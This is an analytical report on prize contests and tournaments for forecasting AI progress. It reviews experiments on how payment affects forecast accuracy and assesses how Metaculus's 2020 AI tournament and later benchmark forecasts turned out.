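A sponsor can also pay for the arguments behind forecasts instead of scoring the forecasts. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for essays that informed or changed its views on AI. The fund put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could cheaply replace human workers in any job, would arrive by 2043 at 20%. An analysis that moved this estimate to 10% or 45% would earn $500,000,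 and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The fund made a similar offer for its estimate of a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential because it lost control of AGI.

These rules gave entrants a reason to be one-sided. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that someone with evidence in both directions would do best to present only the evidence for one. Someone who agreed with the fund's numbers couldn't win the largest prizes, although there were $200,000 prizes for the best reference work or critique. The numbers were the personal estimates of one staff member, Nick Beckstead, and some potential entrants complained that they didn't know what would persuade him.

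The fund planned to reassure people who doubted its impartiality by having a panel of superforecasters review some entries and recommend extra prizes. FTX went bankrupt in November, before this could happen. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, hoped the new contest would encourage people to publish work they had started for the Future Fund's contest. Entrants wrote about either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that loss of control over AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, whose estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from 5% to 50% on the second. Changing a judge's beliefs counted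 for 67% of the assessment and clarifying the underlying concepts for 33%. The judges stayed anonymous so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to one person's views.

The contest drew 135 entries, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). Two essays won $50,000 each. One used interest rates to argue that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other argued that human evolution provides no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable while their alignment fails. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

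Judges might reward people who agree with them. That doesn't seem to have happened in a simple way, since Schukraft described the winning essays as more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. But the judges still had to find an essay's argument convincing, or at least useful, which depends on what they already believe. Adding outside judges with different views would help only partly, because an essay that persuaded only the outsiders wouldn't change the sponsor's decisions.

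The contest achieved little by its main criterion. Schukraft wrote that the winning essays hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay but hadn't thought to enter it.

An essay contest also pays out before anyone knows which arguments were right. In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had made bad estimates of both when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He has long considered AI much more dangerous than most forecasters do, so in his view the prizes probably went to essays that argued in the wrong direction.

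## Do money and competition make forecasts more accurate in experiments?

Prize money is only one possible reason a forecasting tournament goes well. It may make people work harder, but so may the wish to beat other people, which doesn't require money. A contest can also help the organiser identify skilled forecasters. Combining many forecasts reduces error even without payment or competition.

Each explanation calls for a different comparison. An experimenter can test whether pay raises effort by randomly assigning people either to earn money for accuracy or to get the same average amount whatever they forecast. The experimenter can isolate the effect of competition by paying one group according to their rank in accuracy and another according to each person's own accuracy score. An organiser can test whether contests identify skill by checking whether the best forecasters in one contest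 also do well on new questions. Comparing a group's average forecast with the individual forecasts that went into it is enough to measure the benefit of combining them.

### Experiments that vary the payment

The clearest evidence that rewarding accuracy helps is a 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring by Karger and colleagues. People competing for accuracy bonuses worked slightly longer and forecast better than people who could win a bonus only by luck. But the questions closed within weeks, so people could improve their forecasts a lot by looking up current values, such as the oil price. The effects of pay and competition also can't be separated, because the bonuses went to the top five.

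Luckner (2008), in *Predictive Power of Markets*, compared rank prizes with other ways of paying. During the 2006 football World Cup he randomly assigned 60 students to three groups of 20. Each group had its own play-money market on the last 20 matches, with one share for each team's win and one for a draw. The share for the actual outcome paid 100 units. The average payment was €50 in every group, but Luckner divided the money differently:

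| Payment | Trades | Matches nobody traded | Highest-priced outcome was correct | Average total of the three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 each | 1,520 | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 97.7 |
| €500, €300 and €200 for the top three | 962 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 102.8 |
| In proportion to final play-money wealth | 1,319 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 53.3 |

Luckner expected proportional pay to work best, but that market did worst. Guessing at random among the three outcomes would have been right about seven times in 20. He reports the difference between nine and four correct as statistically significant (p = 0.024), but the usual test for comparing two samples of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.09. His figure seems to come from treating the rank group's 45% as an exact rate instead of an estimate.

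The rank prizes didn't clearly beat flat pay either. Luckner counted a match without any trades as a wrong answer, but among the matches students traded, the flat-pay market was right in 7 of 16 (44%) and the rank-prize market in 9 of 18 (50%). Each payment scheme also had only one market, so a few unusually good or bad traders could have caused any of these differences.

Pay for performance did not lead to more trading either. The flat-pay group traded the most, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Students had to trade a small amount each week to get paid, and those on flat pay kept trading after reaching that minimum.

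Luckner attributes the poor result under proportional pay to students' fear of losing part of their €50. Exactly one of the three outcomes had to happen, so the three prices should have added up to about 100, but buyers in this group offered so little that the total was only 53. In a separate test of gambling choices, nearly three quarters of the students avoided risk. Students competing for the rank prizes had no such reason for caution, because finishing fourth paid the same as finishing last. Thin trading probably made the problem worse. Buying all three shares for 53 units would have guaranteed a profit, but there were never enough sellers at the same time.

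Risk aversion can also distort forecasts when an organiser pays by a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster's pay is proportional to 1 minus her Brier score, and four times as much money is worth only twice as much to her. If she believes an event is 80% likely, she does best to report about 74%. A single prize for the top score has the opposite effect, encouraging forecasts that are too extreme. The lotteries that Witkowski and colleagues propose avoid both problems. Each entrant either wins the one prize or doesn't, so even a cautious entrant wants the highest possible chance of winning.

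Hoga and Lehmann note that experiments in economics have often found people misreporting their expectations when they had an incentive to. Luckner's markets, however, don't show clear signs that traders exaggerated their beliefs, which should have produced more very low prices as well as more very high ones. More shares sold for over 60 units in the rank group than in the others, but only 19% sold for less than 20, compared with 32% under flat pay.

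Luckner also summarises research on other tasks. Bonner and colleagues reviewed 131 laboratory experiments in 2000 and found that money improved performance in about half. Pay per unit of output was the most likely to help, followed by tournaments and then fixed pay. In several experiments by Gneezy and Rustichini, people offered a small payment did worse than people offered nothing, although a larger payment worked better than a small one. One of their tasks was collecting donations, which people may do less eagerly when they are paid a little for it. The same could happen in a forecasting contest where a typical active entrant earns a dollar or two an hour, but nobody seems to have tested this.

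How an organiser divides the prizes may also matter. Earlier experiments cited in *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) found that people worked harder on average under schemes with three levels of pay than under comparable schemes with two, because they also tried to avoid coming last. Metaculus's squared rule has many levels of pay at the top but none at the bottom, so it gives nobody a reason to avoid last place.

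In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models predicted what other language models would know. They were right 81.5% of the time when they bet in an imaginary market and 79.1% of the time when they didn't. With nine runs in each condition, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.089). Even if it is real, it is weak evidence that paying people improves their forecasts, since the models had no money to gain.

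### Real money against play money

If financial risk makes people forecast better, real-money markets should be more accurate than play-money markets. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested this on 208 American football games in autumn 2003. They compared two websites: TradeSports, where people traded an average of $7,530 per contract, and NewsFutures, where about 100 people per game traded play money. The richest NewsFutures players could use their play money to bid for a few real prizes worth a few hundred dollars. For each game, the researchers recorded the last price before noon on game day.

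The two sites tied, each with an average Brier score of 0.219. Giving every team a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Based on the published standard errors, the true difference between the sites could be about 0.03 in either direction, which is as large as either site's advantage over the 50% forecasts. But those standard errors were calculated as if the two sets of prices were unrelated, although they were for the same games and typically differed by only three or four percentage points. A rough calculation that accounts for this reduces the margin to about 0.006, which makes the study stronger evidence for a tie than the published standard errors imply.

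Servan-Schreiber's comparison of real-money and play-money football markets is weaker evidence about how money affects a given person, because traders chose which site to use. He also cofounded NewsFutures, the play-money site, and was its chief executive. He and his colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled out. Real money may give people more reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to people who are rich for other reasons. On a play-money site, traders can become rich only by having been right before. Football may also be an unusually easy case for play money, since fans study it for fun and the press covers every team.

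A follow-up by Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) supports this last suspicion. Luckner reports that they compared the same two websites on a wider range of events, including tennis, golf, financial markets and politics. They again found no significant difference for team sports. On the other events, the real-money site was slightly but significantly more accurate, even though it had far less trading, averaging 201 shares per question compared with 7,600 on the other site. Rosenbloom and Notz speculated that traders in team sports use bookmakers' odds as a guide, which would make the two sites more alike. Neither study could isolate the effect of money because the sites also differed in other ways, such as the fee TradeSports charged on every trade.

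Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also found that combined forecasts beat most individual ones. They entered both sites' prices in a football forecasting contest with 1,947 people, and the prices ranked 11th and 12th after 14 weeks. The plain average of all the contestants' forecasts ranked 39th, ahead of about 98% of the contestants.

### Training, teams and elite groups

The Good Judgment Project ran much larger experiments but didn't vary the money. The project was the University of Pennsylvania's entry in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to forecast world events most accurately. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years, which included 199 questions. Everyone who answered at least 25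 questions in a year got $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. Leaderboards showed the scores of the top 10% in each condition, so forecasters competed for status.

The project randomly assigned people to training and to different ways of working. Some got a 45-minute lesson in probability, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some discussed questions in teams of up to 25. Training improved accuracy in both years. Seeing others' forecasts also helped, and working in a team helped more.

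In the second year, the project also put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five elite teams. These were the original superforecasters. On forecasts made in the middle two weeks of each longer question, the average Brier scores, on the scale that runs to 2, were as follows:

| Group | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.39 |
| Working alone, probability training | 0.36 |
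| Team, no training | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 |

People chose which questions to answer, so these averages are not perfectly comparable, but the groups differed in the same way after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty.

The superforecasters may have done well because of their skill, because they worked with each other, or both. The project could have separated these causes by leaving a random half of the top forecasters in ordinary teams, but it moved them all into teams with each other. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the superforecasters' scores fell back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if the first year's ranking had been mostly luck. This is good evidence of skill, although the new teams could have hidden some decline.

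Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give better evidence that selecting good forecasters improves accuracy by itself. They used the first three seasons to identify elite forecasters and compared groups in the fourth. Small elite groups beat ordinary groups three times their size, both in team-based polls and in prediction markets, where each person traded alone. Selecting people mattered much more than the choice between a market and a poll. Forecasters who qualified as elite by earning the most in a market later did as well in polls as those who qualified through polls. Below the elite level, market earnings predicted the next season's ranking less reliably than Brier scores did, perhaps because a single large bet can decide a trader's earnings. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the project's forecasters over two years,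 also found that their skill was surprisingly consistent.

The superforecasters worked much harder than forecasters in ordinary teams, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6, and answering 95 questions, compared with 61. They were paid a flat fee, so prize money can't explain this gap. Competition might, because the superforecasters had a title to live up to. But the gap might also exist because they were working with other keen people, or because keen people had been more likely to qualify. Everyone in the project could see a leaderboard, so there was no group without competition to compare them with.

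Flat pay may also have made teamwork easier, because forecasters didn't lose money by sharing evidence with teammates, as they can when competing for a fixed prize pool. Team members who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate.

The project's forecasters were often overconfident even though they were not paid for accuracy. When they gave an answer a 100% chance during the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update. Such overconfidence makes extremising harder to detect in contests with prizes, because an entrant may be making an ordinary mistake instead of gambling for the prize.

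### Markets against scored polls

The project also tested whether a market combines information better than a poll in which people state probabilities and receive Brier scores. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 people, randomly assigned to a market or a poll, forecast 261 events over two seasons. The market beat the simple average of the polls. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, and corrected the combined forecasts for bias. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. This comparison left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so they can't explain the polls' success.

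Comparisons between markets and polls are hard to interpret because the participants see different information. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, avoided this problem by collecting both kinds of forecast from the same people. Each of the 535 traders had to state their own probability before placing an order. Traders received a flat $250 gift card if they took part in at least 25 questions. Across 113 yes/no questions, market prices had an average Brier score of 0.227, again on the 0-to-2 scale. A simple average of the stated beliefs scored much worse, at 0.283.

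Dana and colleagues then improved the average in three steps, using settings they had chosen on data from earlier forecasters. Keeping only the most recent 20% of beliefs lowered the score to 0.249. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate before lowered it to 0.217. The last step was to move the combined probability p away from 50% with the formula

p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

which turns 70% into 84%, for example. This brought the score to 0.210. Here the organiser extremises the combined forecast, to make up for the caution that averaging introduces, and nobody has to misreport. The three steps together removed about a quarter of the error, with the same people, the same answers and the same pay.

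The beliefs' final score was not significantly better than the market's, but the average of the beliefs and the prices was (p = 0.004), so the beliefs contained information that the prices did not reflect. In the first half of a question's life, the beliefs scored 0.232 and the prices 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, the prices were slightly ahead, 0.185 against 0.191. These results don't show that a poll can replace a market, because the traders saw the current price before they stated their beliefs, and some of the accuracy of "just asking" may have come from the market.

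### What carries over to questions about AI

None of these experiments was about AI. The effect of pay in the 2021 experiment probably carries over to questions that close within weeks, such as which model will top a leaderboard at the end of the month, because an entrant can do well by looking up the current scores. Looking things up helps less with a question about 2030. But most AI questions have no bookmakers' odds to copy, so if Rosenbloom and Notz are right about why play money does so well in team sports, real money might matter more for AI than for football.

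Identifying skilled forecasters is harder with fewer questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper about luck and skill in prediction contests, points out that a forecast ten percentage points from the true probability worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, on the scale that runs from 0 to 1. Chance has a much larger effect. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster always says 50% while a rival is always ten points off. The gap between their scores averages 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 30 independent questions, the better forecaster is ahead only 71% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 270 questions.

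Similar questions make this worse. If the gaps on any two questions have a correlation of 0.05, then 30 questions give only as much information as about 12 independent ones, and the better forecaster is ahead only 64% of the time. The Good Judgment Project had 85 scored questions in its first year, on subjects from Italian politics to fighting at sea, and more than a thousand forecasters to choose from. A contest with 30 questions on AI benchmarks can't select people nearly as reliably, unless the differences in skill are much larger.

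The project's training should carry over only partly to forecasts of AI progress. It taught forecasters to ask how often similar events have happened, which works well for events such as deadly clashes in the East or South China Sea. The project's best forecasters gave one a 20% chance in the last four months of 2011 because that was roughly how often such clashes had occurred. There is no comparable history for the first AI system to do some kind of work, but the lessons on averaging estimates and extending trends still apply to benchmark scores.

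A forecast based on a good base rate can still be badly wrong on a single question. On a question decided by a Chinese fisherman's killing of a South Korean coast guard officer in December 2011, the trained teams scored 1.44, where 2 is the worst possible score. That was slightly worse than untrained people working alone. One such surprise adds 0.013 to an average over the 114 questions of the project's second year. In a contest with eleven questions, like the AI Digest survey, it adds 0.13, which is more than the difference between the average scores of trained teams and untrained people working alone.

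Combining forecasts doesn't require a long track record, so it should help with AI questions too. But if most forecasters underestimate AI progress for the same reason, extremising the combined forecast increases the error. Suppose the crowd gives a milestone a 30% chance. The formula that Dana and colleagues used would lower this to 16%. If the milestone is reached, that raises the Brier penalty from 0.49 to 0.71. An organiser could check whether extremising helps on AI questions only after enough of them have resolved.

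The advantage of polls over markets early in long questions is encouraging for AI, where sponsors often want forecasts several years ahead. However, the longest question in the project's first two years was open for 418 days, and the average was 102. A question about AI in 2030 may be open more than ten times as long as that average, and it is still unknown how polls and markets compare over such a period. In a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues also found that markets with few traders did better if a program always offered to buy and sell. The benefit was largest when a question was new or attracted little trading.

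## How accurate was Metaculus's 2020 prize tournament on AI progress?

In December 2020, Metaculus launched Forecasting AI Progress, a tournament with $50,000 in prizes. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) sponsored it. Open Philanthropy had recommended a $100,000 contract with Metaculus in July 2019, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2019). The tournament is one of the few prize contests on AI old enough for its two-year questions to have resolved.

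### Prizes, rules and dates

Most questions asked for a number on a given date, such as the record score on a benchmark, the number of new papers in a field, the speed of the top supercomputers or the market value of a technology company. They came in three rounds, which looked about 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Each round paid its top five forecasters, and the Bayes Prize paid the top five across all three. The Dreyfus Prize was for essays on the long-term future of AI, and essayists didn't have to forecast. Metaculus set these payments by rank:

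| Rank | 6 months (Maximum Likelihood) | 12 months (Hill Climbing) | 24 months (Deep Learning) | All rounds (Bayes) | Essays (Dreyfus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $2,200 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $2,250 |
| 2nd | $1,500 | $2,000 | $1,750 | $5,000 | $1,750 |
| 3rd | $1,300 | $1,750 | $1,300 | $3,500 | $1,250 |
| 4th | $1,100 | $1,250 | $1,050 | $2,500 | $750 |
| 5th | $900 | $1,000 | $900 | $1,500 | $500 |
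| Total | $7,000 | $9,000 | $7,500 | $20,000 | $6,500 |

Metaculus told entrants that reporting their true beliefs would give them the highest expected score. This is correct, but honest reporting would not necessarily give them the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Metaculus ran the tournament to collect a very large set of AI forecasts over different time frames and learn how best to combine them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). Entrants had to answer every question in a round to qualify for its prizes because Metaculus wanted to measure how accuracy changes with the time horizon, which is harder if different people answer the short-term and long-term questions.

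Entrants also had to answer questions that would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the prizes, usually more than two years later. These questions didn't affect anyone's ranking, but Metaculus thought they might be the most important for understanding the future of AI and wanted the essayists to use the answers. Entrants in the second and third rounds also had to post comments.

Metaculus's pages give different dates for the tournament. The rules list 14 December 2020 to about June 2021, while the main page lists 9 December 2020 to 1 May 2023. A page for the first round lists 20 to 29 April 2020, which must be a mistake.

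The dates on individual questions explain most of this. For example, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020), about a benchmark for labelling photographs, opened on 14 December 2020, closed on 13 February 2021 and resolved on 15 June. The second and third rounds opened one and two months later, and each also took forecasts for about two months. So people made all the prize forecasts between December 2020 and April 2021. The first questions resolved in June 2021 and the last in February 2023, shortly before the official end date. One Metaculus page lists the second round's horizon as six months, but that round's questions were about January 2022, a year after it opened.

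### Better than chance, but by how much?

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. He scored the "Metaculus prediction" as it stood when each question closed. Unlike the community prediction, this combined forecast gives more weight to people with good track records and then makes the result more extreme.

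The tournament forecasts had a mean log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. A flat curve, which treats every value in the question's range as equally likely, scores zero, and about 70% of the tournament forecasts scored higher than that. If the logarithms are natural ones, as in Metaculus's current formula, a score of 0.701 means that the forecast curve was typically about twice as high at the true value as a flat curve, and a score of 2.17 means it was almost nine times as high.

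The other 30% were often too narrow. One question was about what the record would be in June 2021 on COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in photographs. The forecast put half its probability between 57.3 and 57.6, close to the existing record. A better model came out about a month after the question closed, and the answer was 58.7. The forecast scored −2.61, which means that a flat probability curve would have been about 14 times as high as the forecast's curve at the true value.

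Part of the gap between 0.701 and 2.17 may come from how Metaculus set up the questions. If an organiser doubles the width of a question's range and forecasters leave their curves unchanged, the flat curve becomes half as high, so the forecasters' log score rises by ln 2, or 0.69. That is nearly as much as the tournament's mean score. If the site's other questions typically had ranges about four times as wide relative to forecasters' uncertainty, that alone would explain the gap. Many of those questions also stayed open until shortly before the answer was known, whereas the tournament's rounds closed about 4, 10 and 22 months before the dates being forecast.

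A few extreme scores also have a large effect on the mean. The two worst, −8.07 and −5.67, were both on questions about how much performance a graphics chip (GPU) would offer per dollar. Without them the mean would be 0.93. Four high-scoring questions account for half of all the points. On two of these, forecasters correctly expected a benchmark record to barely move. On the other two, about an Atari game, the answer happened to be exactly at the lower end of the permitted range. Without these four the mean would be 0.37. The median, 0.868, is less sensitive to extreme scores.

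### Forecasters underestimated benchmarks and overestimated most other things

To look for bias, Prieto calculated the percentile of the forecast at which each answer fell, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasters are unbiased and well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A statistical test detected no departure from an even spread across all 69 questions, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

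Progress on benchmarks was faster than forecasters expected. Of 32 benchmark questions, 15 had answers above the forecast's 75th percentile, compared with about eight if the forecasts had been well calibrated. Forecasters overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Of 17 questions that counted papers, 15 had answers below the median forecast. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

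AI may have been improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lagged behind. Prieto mentions this interpretation but has doubts about it, because several of the other measures have little to do with AI. The supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no GPUs. The number of papers published in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

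The largest misses outside the benchmarks support his doubts. The median forecast for GPU performance per dollar in January 2022 was three times too high, because cryptocurrency mining and supply problems had pushed prices up. Forecasters expected Alphabet to be worth $1.84 trillion in February 2023, but a slump in technology shares left it worth $1.05 trillion. Neither miss is much evidence of whether forecasters understood AI. The forecasts of the most computation used to train a single AI system are more relevant. For January 2022 the crowd's median was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, and the actual figure was 13,500, according to Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*. One petaFLOPS-day is the number of calculations a machine completes in a day at a million billion per second.

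The benchmark misses were mostly small. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be*, the community prediction for January 2022 was 87% and the answer was 88.3%. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021), the prediction for February 2023 was 62.8 and the answer was 65.4. But forecasters overestimated the number of papers on language processing in the year to January 2022 by 19%. Where they underestimated progress, the answers fell too high on prediction curves that were often very narrow.

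The underestimation also disappears at the longest horizon. The answers to benchmark questions fell, on average, at the 77th percentile of the forecasts in the six-month round, the 65th in the 12-month round and the 47th in the 24-month round, where an unbiased forecaster would average 50. When forecasting a few months ahead, forecasters seem to have wrongly treated the current record as almost final. If no new result appeared while a question was open, they narrowed their probability curves around the old one, and then somebody published a better model before the date in the question.

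Some records didn't change over two years. For example, the best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, was 90.94 in June 2021, January 2022 and February 2023. Researchers may lose interest in a benchmark once little room for improvement remains. Several of the 24-month questions also excluded models trained on extra data, which ruled out one of the main ways to improve scores.

The evidence for each of these patterns is weaker than the number of questions suggests. The 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 different measures, most of which came up two or three times, and the questions about paper counts covered overlapping periods. Prieto found a statistically significant difference between benchmarks and the other categories, but his tests assume that the questions are independent.

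### Longer horizons and larger crowds

Prieto found no relationship between a question's log score and the time from its closing date to its resolution, but his 95% confidence interval includes changes of up to 0.002 per day in either direction. The gap between closing and resolution was about 550 days longer for the 24-month questions than for the six-month ones, so the data are compatible with a difference of up to 1.1 points, which is larger than the mean score. The tournament therefore didn't really settle how accuracy changes with the time horizon, which Metaculus had hoped to measure.

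The number of forecasters made no visible difference to accuracy either. Every question had between about 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto suggests that adding more people to a group that size may bring very little benefit. This result is not evidence about whether 25 people do better than five.

### Other checks of Metaculus's AI forecasts

Three other analyses, which partly overlap with Prieto's, had mixed results. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) used the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life. On 41 yes/no questions about whether some development would happen by a certain date, the community's probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of so few would have been only 2.5%. But AI developments tend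 to speed up or slow down together, so Dillon considered this weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress.

The crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.203. Someone who gave every development a 27% chance would have scored slightly better, at 0.196, although nobody could have known in advance that 27% was the right figure. The numeric forecasts were more clearly flawed. Only two of 16 answers fell inside the middle half of the forecast curve, when about eight should have. Of the 14 answers outside it, eight were on the side of faster progress and six on the side of slower progress, which suggests overconfidence rather than optimism or pessimism.

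In *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, an entry in the tournament's essay contest, Hobbhahn examined 22 questions that resolved in 2021. He judged the community's accuracy and calibration "decent to good" and found no clear bias in any category. With so few questions across four categories, he had little chance of detecting the split that Prieto later found.

In 2023 Metaculus published its own analysis of 152 resolved AI questions, after a critic had described its yes/no forecasts on AI as close to random. For numeric questions it used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This takes every question of the form "will the answer be at most x?", calculates the Brier score of the forecast that the curve implies, and averages the results. Lower is better for both scores:

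| Forecast | 64 yes/no questions (Brier score) | 88 numeric questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| 50%, or a flat curve | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus has an interest in looking accurate, but these results fit Prieto's finding that the forecasts beat chance. On questions about AI, the Metaculus prediction, which is extremised, was better than the community prediction on yes/no questions and worse on numeric ones. Metaculus's research scientist Peter Mühlbacher explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the numeric questions with the worst scores, and that extremising had made this worse. The log score penalises overconfidence more heavily than the CRPS does. Prieto's 0.701 is for the Metaculus prediction, so the community prediction may well have scored higher.

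### Did the prizes make forecasts worse?

Prieto also compared the tournament with an earlier set of AI questions, which Metaculus had run on a separate site in late 2019 and early 2020. The forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Their mean log score on 11 numeric questions was 1.766, more than twice the tournament's 0.701. This difference alone does not show that a small invited group forecasts better than an open contest for money.

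The comparison can't support that, because eleven questions are very few when scores vary this much. If the earlier scores were as spread out as the tournament's, the gap of 1.07 would be about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be luck. The questions were also different, and ranges three times as wide would be enough to produce the whole gap.

The 11 questions that resolved on the separate site may also not be typical. Dillon reported in 2021 that the person who wrote many of its questions planned to resolve up to 40 that were overdue, but 18 months later this still hadn't happened. Even if the invited group was better, its members' skill would be a more obvious explanation than the absence of a $50,000 prize pool, and Prieto doesn't say whether they were paid.

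Prieto suggests that the tournament may have scored below the site's average, despite the prize money, because its questions were harder or because they attracted fewer people or less careful work. Participation figures give some support to the second explanation. Only 15 of the top 100 forecasters on the Bayes Prize leaderboard in Metaculus' *Contests* had answered 75 questions, the most anyone answered. In the 24-month round, 25 of the 76 people listed by Metaculus had answered the maximum of 26 questions, and 30 had answered just one.

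Low pay probably wasn't the main reason. If only those 25 people were eligible for the round's $7,500, they could expect an average of $300 each, or roughly $20 an hour if they spent half an hour on each of the round's 30 questions. That is far more than a typical entrant earns in the Metaculus Cup. Having to answer every question may have discouraged specialists and led those who stayed to rush the questions they knew least about. But even the least popular questions had about 25 forecasters, so a lack of people can't be the whole explanation.

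The tournament's timing matters more for what its results imply today. Entrants made their forecasts more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the outcomes were known before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Prieto wrote in 2023 that the tournament period already felt qualitatively different. Entrants forecast image recognition records and paper counts, and few of the questions resemble those that sponsors ask now. Forecasts may not be biased in the same direction now either, since Epoch AI found that forecasts for 2025 were too low on some benchmarks and too high on others.

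### The long-range questions and the Hypermind contest

Prieto's analysis left 42 questions without a usable answer, and nobody seems to have published an update. At least one has since resolved, a question about miniImageNet, which tests whether a model can recognise a new kind of object after seeing a single example. According to Metaculus, the community prediction for December 2024 was 88.1% and the answer was 86.11%. The record had been the same in February 2023, so this looks like another benchmark that researchers had stopped trying to beat.

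Other questions are due to resolve on 13 December 2026, including a Metaculus question about ImageNet and Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020). The index combines results from several image benchmarks. The community's median forecast is 204, with half the probability between 176 and 247. But the index rose only from 121 to 129 between June 2021 and February 2023, so unless progress has sped up a great deal, forecasters will have overestimated the index. They could update their forecasts until February 2025, so the result won't purely reflect how well they predicted six years ahead.

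Hypermind ran a parallel contest from 16 February to 9 April 2021, with 26 questions about the period to 2023 and about $7,000 in prizes, according to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*. The dates, number of questions and prize money were close to those of Metaculus's 24-month round. Metaculus also barred its entrants from entering Hypermind's contest, which should have kept the two groups of forecasters separate. Comparing the two groups' scores on identical questions would have avoided the problem of different ranges and shown how much the choice of platform and crowd matters. But Prieto considered only the Metaculus forecasts, and Hypermind's results don't appear to have been published.

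## Have later tournaments and paid panels foreseen AI progress?

Hypermind hosted another contest on AI progress in 2021, and its results are public. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his research group had created, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The third tested how well models recognise actions in videos, and the fourth tested how well they recognise pictures altered to fool them.

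Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been accurate and the benchmarks independent, the chance of at least two of the four results falling outside them would have been about 5%. The true chance was probably somewhat higher, because MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models. Still, the MATH forecast was very far off. The record was 6.9% when the contest opened, and forecasters expected it to reach 52% by June 2025, but nearly all of that four-year gain came in the first year.

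A Google model called Minerva raised the record on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasting question resolved. If Google had published the result a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of much too low.

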